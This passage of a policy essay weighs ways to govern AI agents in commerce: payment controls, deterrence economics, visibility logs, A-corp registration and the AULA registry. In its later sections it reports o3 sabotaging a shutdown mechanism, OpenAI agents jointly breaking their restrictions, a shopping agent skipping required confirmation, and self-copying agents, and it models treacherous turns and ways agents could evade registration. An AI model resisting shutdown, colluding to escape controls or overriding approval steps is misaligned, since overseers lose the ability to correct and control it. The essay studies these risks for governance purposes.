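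Tomašev and colleagues see the same collective action problem in keeping agents' trade apart from the human economy, but do not conclude that an open agent economy is inevitable. They describe the permeability between the two economies as "controllable" and propose ways to control it.

### Is it inevitable?

Barnett and colleagues make a much stronger claim. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, and say that barriers can delay the water but never keep it out. Their evidence is that separate inventors often arrive at the same thing. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, on different continents, independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish had both developed irrigation, professional armies and cities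 laid out in grids before they met.

They admit that many countries have held back nuclear power, but explain that coal, oil and gas could do the same job at a similar price. They say human cloning would take decades to give anyone much of an advantage. They expect bans to fail when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no substitute, and they think AI that fully replaces workers is such a technology.

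In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that this is closer to faith than to history. His title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. More recently, governments and investors paid for renewable energy long before it could compete with fossil fuels, and now it can. Drago thinks people could do the same for AI that helps workers rather than replacing them, particularly because AI companies depend on a small number of researchers who can choose what to work on.

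He also complains that nothing could prove Barnett and colleagues wrong, because they can say a technology's advantage was overwhelming whenever people fail to stop it, and that it wasn't whenever they succeed. This seems partly fair, since "overwhelming" is vague enough to fit most apparent counterexamples. But the claim isn't empty, because one can check in advance whether a technology has a cheap substitute or would take decades to pay off. Drago makes a weaker argument when he says that people who believe in an inevitable future shouldn't need to recruit anyone for it. The founders of Mechanize could believe that automation is certain and still want it to come sooner, or want to be the ones who profit from it.

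Drago also has a stake, since he cofounded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve one person. He hopes for an economy with billions of such models trading and completing tasks for their users, which would put far more agents into markets than there are today. He disagrees with Mechanize about whether AI should replace workers, but his essay offers little support for keeping agents out of shops.

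The argument from demand establishes that someone will want almost any useful kind of agent, but it doesn't follow that anyone can have one at scale. A determined hobbyist can run an agent on a computer at home. Before millions of people can shop with one, though, a company has to offer it openly, shops have to let it in and banks have to approve its payments. These companies have a lot to lose by breaking the law, and any of them can refuse to take part. They can do less about agents built on open-weight models, and even a few hobbyists may be a concern if one of their agents can earn money and copy itself.

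### Who would want an agent without an owner

People want user-directed agents because shoppers get what they want with less effort, and they want delegated agents because those earn money for their owners. Neither reason applies to an ownerless agent, which keeps its earnings. The test that Barnett and colleagues propose also suggests that a ban on ownerless agents might hold, because the same software with an owner who collects the profit is a very close substitute. A firm that can't use ownerless agents loses nothing to its rivals.

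Some people want autonomous agents anyway. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 people who had deployed "self-sovereign" agents and analysed ten recorded talks. Such an agent holds the secret key to its own cryptocurrency wallet and may run in a sealed part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner cannot inspect or alter.

The main motive found in the interviews was distrust of other people. One interviewee said that AIs won't trick people the way humans do. Another explained that investors like an agent to hold the key to a wallet because then no human can suddenly sell off everything in it. Others distrusted companies with central control. Agents also appeal because they can keep applying an organisation's rules after its members leave, and because nobody has to get up at three in the morning to sign a transaction. These people seem to want an agent without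 an owner only because an owner could tamper with it.

People also want agents so they can speculate on them. Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the artist Andy Ayrey, received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen in 2024. Its fans then launched a token that was briefly worth about $1 billion. One interviewee said that buyers treat such tokens as a game and don't much mind losing their money. Ayrey considered handing the chatbot's assets to a charitable trust with human trustees, which would have given the chatbot something like an owner again.

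Thirteen interviews can show that these motives exist, but not how common they are. The researchers contacted known developers and asked them to suggest others, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented. Several interviewees also work for companies that sell computing services to such agents.

Profit seems to be a more ordinary motive, and it usually leads people to keep control. Hu and Fangting (2026) say in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that people put agents on blockchains mainly to earn money. The person who deploys the agent keeps the owner's keys, sets its goal and collects the surplus, so the agent is a delegated one. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider in *Self-Sovereign Agent* agents that pay for copies of themselves. Each copy might keep all its income, share a wallet with the developer, or keep a private wallet and pay the developer part of any surplus. Qu, Zhao and colleagues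 expect the versions that pay the developer to appear first, because developers earn money from them.

Qu and colleagues add that someone might release a fully independent agent as an open-ended experiment, in the spirit of Bitcoin. A few people would welcome this in principle. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes agents that rent their own computing power and hire other agents, so that they no longer need human sponsors.

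An agent can also lose its owner without anyone intending it, as Pip might if whoever started it stopped paying attention. Hu and Fangting add that owners die or lose their keys, and the agent goes on trading. Most of their paper is fiction set in 2035, and they don't count real cases, but the mechanism is plausible and may be the most important link between demand and ownerless agents. If millions of people run delegated agents for profit, some will abandon them, and a rule against deliberately releasing ownerless agents wouldn't prevent this.

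Like Automaton, other supposedly independent agents still depend on somebody. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, notes that an administrator can still shut down the servers of agents with wallets. One developer whom Hu and colleagues interviewed said that most agents collapse when someone cuts off their data feeds or their access to outside software. Another said that their team considered itself legally responsible for what its agent did because the team controlled whether it kept running. Even Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents launch tokens and breed successors, had a kill switch that stopped any agent whose market value fell for two weeks.

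Luna didn't come close to covering its costs, and Qu and colleagues found little evidence that any agent can do so for long. They cite one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. In a 2025 test on real freelance projects, a leading agent completed only 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard. Newer models would probably do better, but an agent can complete a project and still lose money on it. Qu and colleagues know of no thorough test that measures both income and costs.

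A government that banned shopping agents would take them away from millions of users and the companies that serve them. A ban on deliberately releasing ownerless agents would inconvenience far fewer people, many of whom could get most of what they want from an agent with an owner.

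## The case for raising the cost and visibility of using agents

A government could let most agents trade while making harmful uses more expensive and making it easier to trace an agent's actions to a person. Tomar (2026), in *The Coming Era of Autonomous Economies*, writes that the goal should be traceability and human oversight, not stopping agents from taking part. Supporters of this approach only have to show that a rule would change enough behaviour to be worth the trouble it causes, even if it doesn't keep every forbidden agent out.

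### Payments as a place to intervene

In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), Peter Denton argues that payments are a good place to apply such rules. Denton works in payments operations at the Bank of England, but he published the post on a staff blog, and it doesn't represent the Bank's position.

Denton starts with controls on computer chips. Governments can limit who trains the most powerful models by controlling advanced chips, because chips are easy to count and detect, and the few companies that make them can refuse to sell. But chip controls do little about models that have already been trained, and a trained model can become much more capable when it gains access to tools such as a web browser. He thinks money may be one of the most useful tools. In a 2023 test, for example, GPT-4 recruited a worker through the site Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA.

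Financial activity has the same four properties as chips. It is quantifiable because every payment has an amount that a rule can refer to. It is concentrated because a small number of banks, card networks and payment companies handle most transactions. It is detectable because these firms can observe what passes through them, and excludable because they can refuse it. Denton borrows from the political scientists Farrell and Newman, who argue that a government with authority over the main firms in a global network can watch and block what flows through it. Sanctions and rules against money laundering already depend on this ability. They don't catch everyone, but Denton writes that "enforcement need not be perfect" as long as it adds enough friction to the behaviour governments want to discourage.

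Detectability looks like the weakest of the four. A bank can see a $500 payment without knowing that an agent made it, and most of Denton's proposals require the bank to know.

Denton also claims that withdrawing financial access could work as a kill switch, because AI systems without it cannot act at a meaningful scale. This seems too strong. The OpenAI agents that worked together to break the company's restrictions apparently didn't have to buy anything, since OpenAI was already paying for the computers they ran on. Losing financial access would matter much more to an agent that pays for its own servers.

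### Denton's five tools

Denton lists five possible regulations without much detail, but it is fairly easy to see how they might apply to an agent that orders stock for a small online shop.

The first is compulsory registration of any wallet that an agent controls. The shop's owner would have to register the wallet in her name, so an investigator could find her if the agent placed fraudulent orders. The second is tighter management of APIs, the interfaces programs use to send each other requests. A bank could give the agent its own key, limit what the agent could request with it, and cancel the key without closing the owner's account. Third, a regulator could cap the agent's spending or restrict its purpose, for example by letting it spend at most $1,000 a day, and only with suppliers. Fourth, the bank could flag unusual activity. If the agent tried to rent a hundred servers, a person would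 review the transaction before it went through. Finally, authorities could prepare powers to deny service to agents in high-risk situations, such as when thousands of them start draining accounts at once.

These tools seem better suited to large losses than to ordinary mistakes. Denton mentions a Washington Post journalist whose shopping agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip, without asking him for confirmation as it was supposed to. Registration would have identified the journalist, but nobody needed to identify him. A $50 cap would have allowed the purchase, and a bank would be unlikely to flag a grocery order. The most useful safeguard would have been an approval step that the agent couldn't skip.

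Denton wants a two-tier financial system, in which people keep their present freedom to use money and agents face extra restrictions. This system would be easiest to apply to delegated agents with their own wallets. An ownerless agent would have nobody to register its wallet, so it would have to go without one or use one registered in somebody else's name. A user-directed agent that types a shopper's card number into a web page would probably stay in the human tier, because the bank would see an ordinary card payment. Denton expects the boundary between human and agent activity to blur.

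He also likes that governments could relax these controls if fears about agents proved exaggerated. They could also divide the work. A central bank might hold the emergency powers, while consumer regulators run the register and industry bodies set interface standards.

Officials have moved some way towards Denton's view that agents need their own rules. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that expecting a person to approve every action was probably unrealistic. Reuters reported that the Bank was considering kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown (Seers, 2026). Such a switch would temporarily stop everyone's trading, whereas Denton's tools would apply only to agents.

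In *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, Prem Munday (2026), another member of the Bank's staff, identifies two practical difficulties. The first is that payment systems rely on the same input producing the same result, but an agent may word a request differently each time or retry a payment in an unexpected way. The systems therefore need to detect errors that a person would rarely make. The second is that standards are fragmented. Some ways of identifying an agent work only with one card network, so an agent registered with one company may be unknown to another. Munday asks whether a central body should make agent identity compulsory, but doesn't answer.

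### When a penalty stops someone

Whether friction changes behaviour depends on what people gain by ignoring the rule. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if they expect to get more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. Applied to agents, a simple version of this says that someone goes on using a forbidden agent when

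b > c + pF

Here b is the user's gain over the best lawful alternative, c is the added cost of using the forbidden agent, p is the chance of detection, and F is the penalty. The formula assumes that detection always leads to the penalty and that people treat a 5% chance of losing $10,000 the same as a certain loss of $500.

Suppose a shop sells scarce games consoles and allows one per customer, and a reseller uses an unregistered agent to get around the limit. In this example, with invented numbers, the agent earns him $2,000 a year more than he could make lawfully, and he spends an extra $300 on accounts and on disguising the software. He has a 5% chance of being caught, which would cost him $10,000. His expected cost is therefore $300 + 0.05 × $10,000 = $800. He still expects to be $1,200 better off, so he carries on.

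To deter him, the expected penalty has to exceed $1,700. Either the chance of detection would have to rise above 17% with the same fine, or the fine would have to rise above $34,000 with the same chance of detection. Friction would lower the expected penalty needed. If the agent cost him an extra $800 to use, a chance of detection above 12% would be enough.

In the formula, doubling either p or F doubles the expected penalty. People with experience of the courts generally thought that the probability of punishment mattered more than its severity, although Becker found no prominent theory that explained why. If they were right, better detection would deter more people than a proportionate increase in fines.

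A higher cost deters the people who gain least from using an agent. Suppose 1,000 people use the forbidden agent, their gains are spread evenly between nothing and $4,000 a year, and each faces the reseller's expected cost of $800. About 200 people would stop, but that fifth of the users accounts for only 4% of the total gain. If every user does the same amount of harm, the rule removes a fifth of the harm. But in fraud, the user's gain is usually somebody else's loss, so the rule might remove only about 4% of the harm.

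Raising a fine costs a government less than hiring investigators, but the offender may not have the money to pay it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls people "judgment proof" if they can't pay everything a court finds they owe. Suppose the reseller works through a company that holds $500, and no court holds him personally liable. Even if he were certain to be caught, he would lose only that $500 plus the $300 he spends on the agent, so he would still make a profit however large the fine. Shavell (2005) examines requiring minimum assets and liability insurance for people who take part in a risky activity. A government could similarly require the owner of a registered agent to leave a deposit, but this wouldn't deter the reseller, who never registered.

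Governments and companies can also reduce b by improving the lawful alternative. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose "agent channels", separate entrances through which a website or payment service deals with agents. If a service let agents make more requests per minute there than on its ordinary pages, people would have a reason to use the channel even without a penalty. They warned that the proposal might be urgent, because agents then struggled with pages designed for people but might soon manage them. Agents on Forter's network now place most of their orders through ordinary pages, so the incentive is probably weaker. It also wouldn't sway the reseller, because no lawful channel would let him exceed the limit on consoles.

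### Agents that nobody can punish

Fines may not deter an agent that has no owner. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that AI agents don't by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how fines or prison could deter them. Developers could build agents that do value these things, but an agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with the person it worked for, and one that cared about its freedom might resist being switched off.

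Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *How to Count AIs* that a penalty doesn't need to hurt or frighten an agent to deter it, because an agent tends to pursue its goal and may avoid actions that make the goal harder to reach. This is plausible for a program like Automaton, which stops when its wallet is empty. But the agent would have to consider the risk of a fine when planning, and a court would have to be able to collect the fine. A court that can take money out of an agent's wallet can usually freeze the wallet too, so in practice the fine would differ little from loss of access.

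If F drops out, the added cost c still matters, even though it doesn't deter the agent. Imagine an ownerless agent that earns $600 a month and spends $550 on its model and server. If a rule forced it to pay $100 a month to use a bank account, it would lose $50 a month and eventually stop running. If the same agent earned $5,000 a month, it could easily pay the $100. The added cost would therefore remove barely profitable ownerless agents and leave the more profitable ones, which worry people most.

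Losing access could stop even a profitable agent, unless it can get access elsewhere. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that an agent under sanction could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company can escape its debts by starting another. Cutting off one wallet would achieve little if ten copies of the agent had their own.

Even when an agent has no owner, the threat of a fine or prison may deter some hobbyists from releasing it as an experiment, but others could conceal their involvement. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) discusses creators who hide their connection to an agent to avoid liability, and agents that create untraceable copies to collect payments for them. In both cases the probability of punishment, p, could be close to zero, and then even an enormous penalty, F, would deter hardly anyone.

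### What visibility adds

A rule that deters nobody could still be useful if it lets officials see much more of what agents do. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define visibility as information about who uses certain agents, and where, why and how. They suggest using identifiers to show which agent is involved, monitoring agents as they act, and keeping logs that investigators can read afterwards.

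The most obvious benefit is attribution. If several people report scams by the same agent, a regulator could match its identifier to a record of who deployed it, and ask that company to investigate or shut it down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a persistent identifier for each running copy of an agent, because a thousand copies of the same software may work for a thousand different people. An agent can also divide a harmful task among other agents it creates, so that each part looks innocent, and linked identifiers would help an investigator connect the parts. CEPS's *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026) argues that no rule for agents is reliable without some way to trace them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) suggests a way to trace agents without requiring everyone to register in advance.

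Visibility can also provide earlier warning of problems. A company that runs agents for its customers can see everything they do, while a shop or bank sees only the requests it receives. Either could flag a very large payment or an agent that rents a lot of computing power. Some problems can be seen only by combining information about many agents. One agent that moves money quickly between accounts may be harmless, but thousands that do so at once could overload a bank or crash a market. Logs are needed to detect problems that emerge slowly. A biased hiring agent may make no single decision that looks wrong, and the pattern might become clear only after years of hiring.

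Finally, someone who can see an agent's activity may be able to suspend it. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing a flagged action until the company running the agent confirms that the user approved it, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. Agent channels would allow a cruder response. If a malicious instruction were spreading from agent to agent, a payment service could close its agent channel and keep serving people through the ordinary one, though this would stop only the agents that used the agent channel.

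Kolt observes that monitoring alone identifies problems without penalising or preventing them. A record of a fraudulent payment is little help if nobody reads it until the money has gone. Suspending an agent can also be disruptive if a business depends on it. Pausing an agent that is buying a television delays the shopper by a few minutes, but pausing one that orders a hospital's medicines might do more damage than the error it was about to make.

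Better visibility should also raise p, the chance of being caught, which would deter some of the people who would otherwise continue. The reseller would stop only if his chance of being caught more than tripled.

### Objections and replies

Honest users also pay for these controls. Suppose the rule that stopped 200 users of the forbidden agent also cost a million honest users $5 a year each in fees and wasted time. That would total $5 million a year, or $25,000 for each person deterred. The rule would be worth having only if those 200 people had, on average, been doing at least that much harm a year, or if visibility also reduced the harm done by the 800 who carried on.

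The burden on users can depend on the risk. Chan and colleagues want more detailed records for agents that do more dangerous things, and they point to US futures regulators, who collect identifying information about traders above a certain volume. A shopper with a $50 cap might not need to register at all. This would greatly reduce the burden on honest users, but it would encourage dishonest ones to divide their activity into amounts too small to attract attention. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes a case in which someone defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from many fake accounts.

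Serious offenders can adapt in other ways. They can steal an honest agent's identifier, or run an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company monitors it. They may also find a careless certifier. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking, and one study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

Supporters can answer that adapting costs money, which raises c, and that many offenders are lazy or incompetent. Running agents on a large scale also takes a lot of computing power, which most people would rent, so a cloud company might notice what they were doing. This is a good answer if the main concern is fraud, because a rule that prevented half of all scams would be worth having even if the cleverest criminals escaped. But neither this answer nor Denton's view that enforcement need not be perfect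 does much to address the fear of a single agent that can earn money, copy itself and resist being switched off, because that agent would probably be among the hardest to stop.

Controls on agents' payments could also become controls on people. If agents do most of someone's shopping, banking and letter-writing, a log of the agents' actions is roughly a log of that person's life. That log may be easier to collect than information from the person directly, because a few companies run most of the agents. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could abuse this for surveillance, and that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. They don't give an example of this happening with agents, but the incentive is clear. The power to suspend agents raises a similar problem. Denton's two tiers are supposed to protect people's control over their own money, but suspending an agent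 would still affect a person who has come to rely on it to pay the rent.

Several safeguards could reduce these risks. An independent intermediary might record who is behind each agent and reveal a name only for a good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Researchers could receive statistics without names, and an official who wanted to identify someone might first have to convince an outside adjudicator. A company can sometimes monitor agents without keeping records, by checking each action as it happens and then deleting the data. Deleting the data protects privacy, but it also removes the evidence an investigator would need later to identify who was responsible.

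Denton's point that these controls are reversible is only partly reassuring. A regulator could quickly raise a spending cap, but the police and the tax office might not want to give up a register of everyone who uses an agent, because it would be useful to them for purposes unrelated to AI.

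## The case for admitting agents under a registered legal form

Denton's controls would track and limit an agent's payments, but the agent would still have no legal standing. Some scholars think agents should operate through a legal form of their own, so that their assets are visible and a court can seize them if the agents cause harm. The most detailed proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which the lawyers Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein set out in *How to Count AIs*.

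### How an A-corp would work

An A-corp is a company that people own and AI agents run. Suppose Maria wants an agent to run an online shop. She forms an A-corp, puts $20,000 into it and registers herself as its owner. Many US states let the owners of an ordinary LLC stay anonymous, but Maria would have to disclose her name. If she later sold the company, the sale would take effect only once it was on the public record.

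The A-corp can own stock, make contracts, sue and be sued. If it fails, Maria normally loses only her $20,000, because Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would give owners limited liability by default. A court could still make her pay more if she had put in too little money for the risks, mixed the company's money with her own, or ordered wrongdoing herself.

The company also has an identification number and a secret cryptographic key, which Maria gives to the agent acting as manager. Anything signed with this key counts as an act of the A-corp. The manager can give other agents part of its power by issuing them tokens. One token might let an agent compare suppliers without spending anything, while another lets an agent order up to $100 of stock until Friday.

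When an agent places an order, the supplier checks its token against a national register. The check takes a fraction of a second, and web browsers already confirm the identity of websites in much the same way. If the order is for $150, the check fails and the supplier refuses the order. Each signed order also leaves a record, so an investigator could trace the order from the token to the manager's key and then to Maria.

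An ordinary company can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp couldn't, because the law would not recognise its agent as a separate party to blame. If the manager gave a dishonest agent too much power, the A-corp would be liable for whatever the agent did.

Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that govern themselves through software, so letting agents register under a legal form may require less legal change than it seems. The Ohio bill that would keep AI systems out of company management would probably forbid such registration.

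The proposal would admit fewer agents than its name suggests. Maria's agent is a delegated one, and an ownerless agent couldn't have an A-corp unless somebody let it use their name. User-directed agents would also need an A-corp, because Arbel, Goldstein and Salib eventually want registration for any agent that takes significant public actions on a person's behalf. That seems excessive for an agent that is only buying a television. They also describe a lighter version that would cover only riskier fields such as finance and healthcare.

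### Which person, and which agent

*How to Count AIs* opens with an imagined case in which someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults other companies' models and sends out cheaper agents to look for nearby connections. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

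"Thin" identity means knowing which person is responsible for an act. If the defence contractor's network had accepted only agents with a valid token, investigators could have found the A-corp and its owner. Banks get the same kind of knowledge from know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

"Thick" identity means identifying the agent responsible in a way that lets the law penalise it. This is harder because it isn't obvious what counts as one agent. If each of the seventeen copies cares only about its own task, fining one will not deter the others. If they share a goal and pool their money, one can take the blame while another keeps the money, so a court would have to treat them as one agent.

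A test by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that whether an AI resists shutdown depends partly on the model and the situation. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the mechanism meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. If so, penalising one copy might achieve little. The behaviour could also be a response to the wording of the prompt.

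Supporters of registration argue that thin identity is not enough because an agent's owner may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even a careful and solvent owner can't foresee everything an agent will decide. Supporters compare the agent to an employee who commits a murder at work. The law may hold the employer liable too, but it would be strange to let the murderer go free, since the murderer could most easily have prevented the crime.

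An A-corp is supposed to produce thick identity without anyone having to work out its agents' goals. It holds the money that pays for the computing power its agents need to run. A manager that shares its key with an agent that has other goals could lose everything, so it has good reason to give broad powers only to agents that share its goals and narrow tokens to the rest. Managers that choose badly will run out of money, and their A-corps will disappear. Each surviving A-corp should behave like a single agent with fairly consistent goals, which a fine on the company would set back.

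Human companies work somewhat like this, so the argument is plausible, but it is untested. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib have built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as legal penalties change. The simulation supports the claim that agents respond to incentives, but it doesn't show that many agents would organise themselves into a coherent company.

The mechanism also selects for A-corps that keep their money, including those that cheat customers without getting caught. Even a fine that is certain to be imposed can't take more than the company holds, which is Shavell's problem of the offender who can't pay.

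### Why registration would have to be compulsory

Even if no law required registration, some sellers would prefer to deal with registered agents, particularly sellers who give credit and might need to sue. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib doubt that this preference would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, so couldn't have insisted on a registered one. An agent can present false credentials. Sometimes both sides want secrecy, as when a money launderer finds a willing partner. Other businesses may prefer not to ask whether an agent is registered, because checks cost money and can lose them a sale.

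They therefore want the law to require agents to register and show their credentials, and to require businesses that deal with agents to check those credentials. The penalties might include making a business jointly liable if it fails to check, keeping unregistered agents out of the financial system, and prosecuting people who present fraudulent credentials. The duty on businesses seems the most important part for agents that have suppliers but no owner to punish.

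However, a business can perform this duty only if it knows its customer is an agent. People buying for themselves would face no new checks, so the obvious way for an unregistered agent to avoid the checks is to pass as a person.

*How to Count AIs* also leaves a question about privacy unresolved. It compares the credential to a credit card, which a shop can accept while only the bank knows whose it is. But it would also put the ownership of A-corps on a public record, so a shop could presumably look up who was behind an order unless the register restricted access.

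### Registration as a condition of trading

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival design called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Under AULA, an agent is a registered object, much like a ship, rather than a company. It owns nothing, and every duty falls on an identified person or firm. The public could search the register by agent but not by the name of the person or firm responsible, which the registrar would reveal only as the law allowed.

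Under AULA, the responsible person signs a mandate that states what the agent may do, partly in ordinary language and partly in code. Before the agent acts, another program compares the action with the mandate and can allow it, refuse it or refer it to a named person. A-corp tokens can also block an action in advance, but AULA doesn't depend on giving the agent itself a reason to behave.

An ownerless agent can't register under AULA, because registration requires clear ownership. A registered agent can lose its authority if its credential expires or if it doesn't contact the control system often enough. This could deal fairly well with delegated agents that people abandon, because businesses using AULA would begin to refuse them without anyone having to notice that their owners had gone. It would work only if a person had to take some action to renew the credential, since otherwise an agent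 could keep renewing its own.

Blycha and colleagues compare registering agents to the rules that companies must be registered before they trade and cars before they use public roads. They don't think a government has to act first, because any organisation can refuse unregistered agents. They argue that as more organisations do so, unregistered agents have fewer places to get computing power, payment or data.

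They are particularly worried about agents that copy themselves, and cite a test by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials, though the testers had made breaking in trivial. AULA would block the copies later, when they tried to sell their work or use stolen credentials to get more computing power, but would not prevent the break-in itself.

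The claim that harm falls as the registered share rises is still an assertion. A simulation comparing agents under AULA with agents under existing controls is running at a supercomputing facility, but Blycha and colleagues had no quantitative results in November 2026. They call their statements that AULA may prevent particular failures "design claims" that still need a formal specification and an explicit account of possible attacks. They accept that somebody with "means and motive" could operate outside the system, though at a higher cost. Two companies, Nooriam and LexChip, have applied for patents on the design, so they have a commercial interest in governments adopting it.

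### What one reseller can undo

The benefit probably would not rise steadily with the share of companies that refuse unregistered agents. Suppose 1,000 companies rent out servers and 900 of them refuse. An agent that asked companies at random would need about ten attempts to find one that accepted it. If 990 refused, it would need about 100 attempts, which might take software a few minutes. A 90% refusal rate therefore doesn't remove 90% of an agent's access, although the companies that still accept such agents might charge more or run out of servers.

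The rule works better when a service has few suppliers, so registration would matter most at chokepoints and least in markets with thousands of small sellers. Suppose five firms offer a service, and each independently has a 10% chance of accepting unregistered agents. The chance that at least one accepts them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If an agent needs four such services, the chance that it can get all four is about 3%.

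One reseller can undo much of this. If a registered company rents servers from the 900 careful sellers and lets anyone use them for 20% more, an unregistered agent can get a $100 server for $120. All 900 sellers checked a valid credential and did nothing wrong, but their refusal to serve unregistered agents now only raises the price those agents pay.

The duty to check therefore has to bind the reseller too. A fine might not deter a reseller with little money, and if it lost its registration, its owner could start another company. A deposit would help. Blycha and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach that requires a bond for the fullest level of registration. A government could demand a bond from anyone who resells access to computing power or payments.

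A government could also hold the 900 sellers liable for what their resellers do. The sellers would then watch resellers more carefully, but they might also drop honest ones, and reselling servers is an ordinary business. A narrower rule would make resellers pass each customer's credential to the original seller, which would be liable only if it ignored a missing credential or obvious warning signs. AULA similarly requires the credentials of an agent's copies to trace back to a registered agent. A dishonest reseller could still claim to be using all the servers itself, so sellers would have to look for customers whose use didn't fit their business.

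The reseller could also be a single person. An ownerless agent might pay someone to rent a server in their own name, and that person wouldn't need an A-corp. Few people could profitably do this for thousands of agents, but an agent that copies itself may need only one such person.

### Identities that are cheap to replace

Sellers might hope to avoid all this by relying on reputation, as people do when they buy from a stranger with good reviews. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) uses an economic model to examine when this would work. In the model, an agent's reputation depends on its ratings and the length of the record behind them, and a better reputation brings more business. The agent can keep working honestly, which requires effort, or take some of the money customers have entrusted to it and start again with a worse reputation.

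In a simplified version, cheating pays when

G > L + k + S

Here G is what the agent can take, L is the profit it loses while it rebuilds its reputation, k is the direct cost of starting again, and S is any deposit it forfeits.

Suppose an agent earns $1,000 a month and holds $5,000 that customers have paid in advance. If it cheats them and keeps the money, it can buy a new identity for $10 and, after two months without income, earn $1,000 a month again. It gains $5,000 and loses $2,010, a net gain of $2,990, and can do the same again later. If customers took six months to trust a newcomer, cheating would lose the agent $6,010, and it would do better by staying honest.

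A better reputation doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to cheat. If it doubled both the monthly profit and the advance payments, an agent that cheated would lose more future profit but also keep more of its customers' money, and would come out $5,990 ahead.

A deposit of more than $2,990 would have deterred the agent in the first example, but the deposit has to grow with the business. Gatta and colleagues note that deposits also make honest work more expensive and can reduce the effort an agent puts into it. Their work is a theory of incentives and does not measure how often agents cheat. The comparison depends heavily on how quickly customers trust a new identity, and making every newcomer wait six months would be hard on honest newcomers.

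Registration could make an identity harder to discard. If Maria closes an A-corp after it cheats its customers, her name will appear on the next one. But this helps only if somebody checks her history, and she could pay other people to act as owners. She might also run ten A-corps at once and abandon each one when it gets into trouble. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect the cost of registering and funding each company to discourage this, so the deterrent depends heavily on how high that cost is.

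*How to Count AIs* says it will address criminals who switch identities and catastrophic harms that happen only once, but its section on objections covers neither. The second omission may be more serious. If the gain from cheating, G, is large enough, an agent will cheat even if it can never rebuild its reputation, and no realistic deposit would deter it.

### Giving an agent something to lose

Salib and Goldstein argued in earlier papers that giving AI basic economic rights, such as owning property and making contracts, would make people safer. An AI system whose goals differ from ours will probably seek resources to pursue them. It has to hide or steal those resources if it has no lawful way to get them, but if it can earn and keep them, it has something to lose by fighting people.

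Suppose an agent values taking control at 100, has a 10% chance of succeeding, and would be left with nothing if it failed. The attempt has an expected value of 10, so the agent tries if its lawful future is worth only 2, but not if economic rights raise that to 15. These numbers are invented, and the conclusion changes if the agent becomes powerful enough to have a 50% chance of success. The attempt is then worth 50, and the same rights no longer prevent it.

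This objection concerns "treacherous turns", in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. An A-corp might make this happen sooner by helping the agent acquire money. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib give three answers besides the argument from rights.

An A-corp's wealth is visible, so a court can confiscate it. But courts usually confiscate property after somebody has broken the law, and an agent planning a treacherous turn might not break any laws until it was ready. Visibility would still help if governments limited how much any one A-corp could own.

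Arbel, Goldstein and Salib also expect other A-corps to help stop one that turned against people, because they would all profit from peaceful trade. This depends on the agents not siding with each other. The OpenAI agents that broke their restrictions in 2026 did so together. Unlike A-corps, they had no property to protect, but A-corps run by copies of the same model might cooperate too. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib suggest that governments could require developers to train models in different ways, which would make shared goals less likely.

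Finally, managers would have to guard against disloyal agents inside their own companies, and might invent monitoring tools that people could use too, though nobody can count on this.

Another difficulty with the argument from rights is that the people who own an A-corp can take out all its money and close it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib admit this in a footnote, and suggest that owners of successful A-corps might let the agents spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. An agent that doubts its owner will do this has much less to lose. Human ownership provides thin identity, but it weakens the agent's stake in the company, on which both thick identity and the argument from rights depend. Stronger rights for agents would increase that stake, but would also make it harder for people to take the money back.

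### Wealth and political influence

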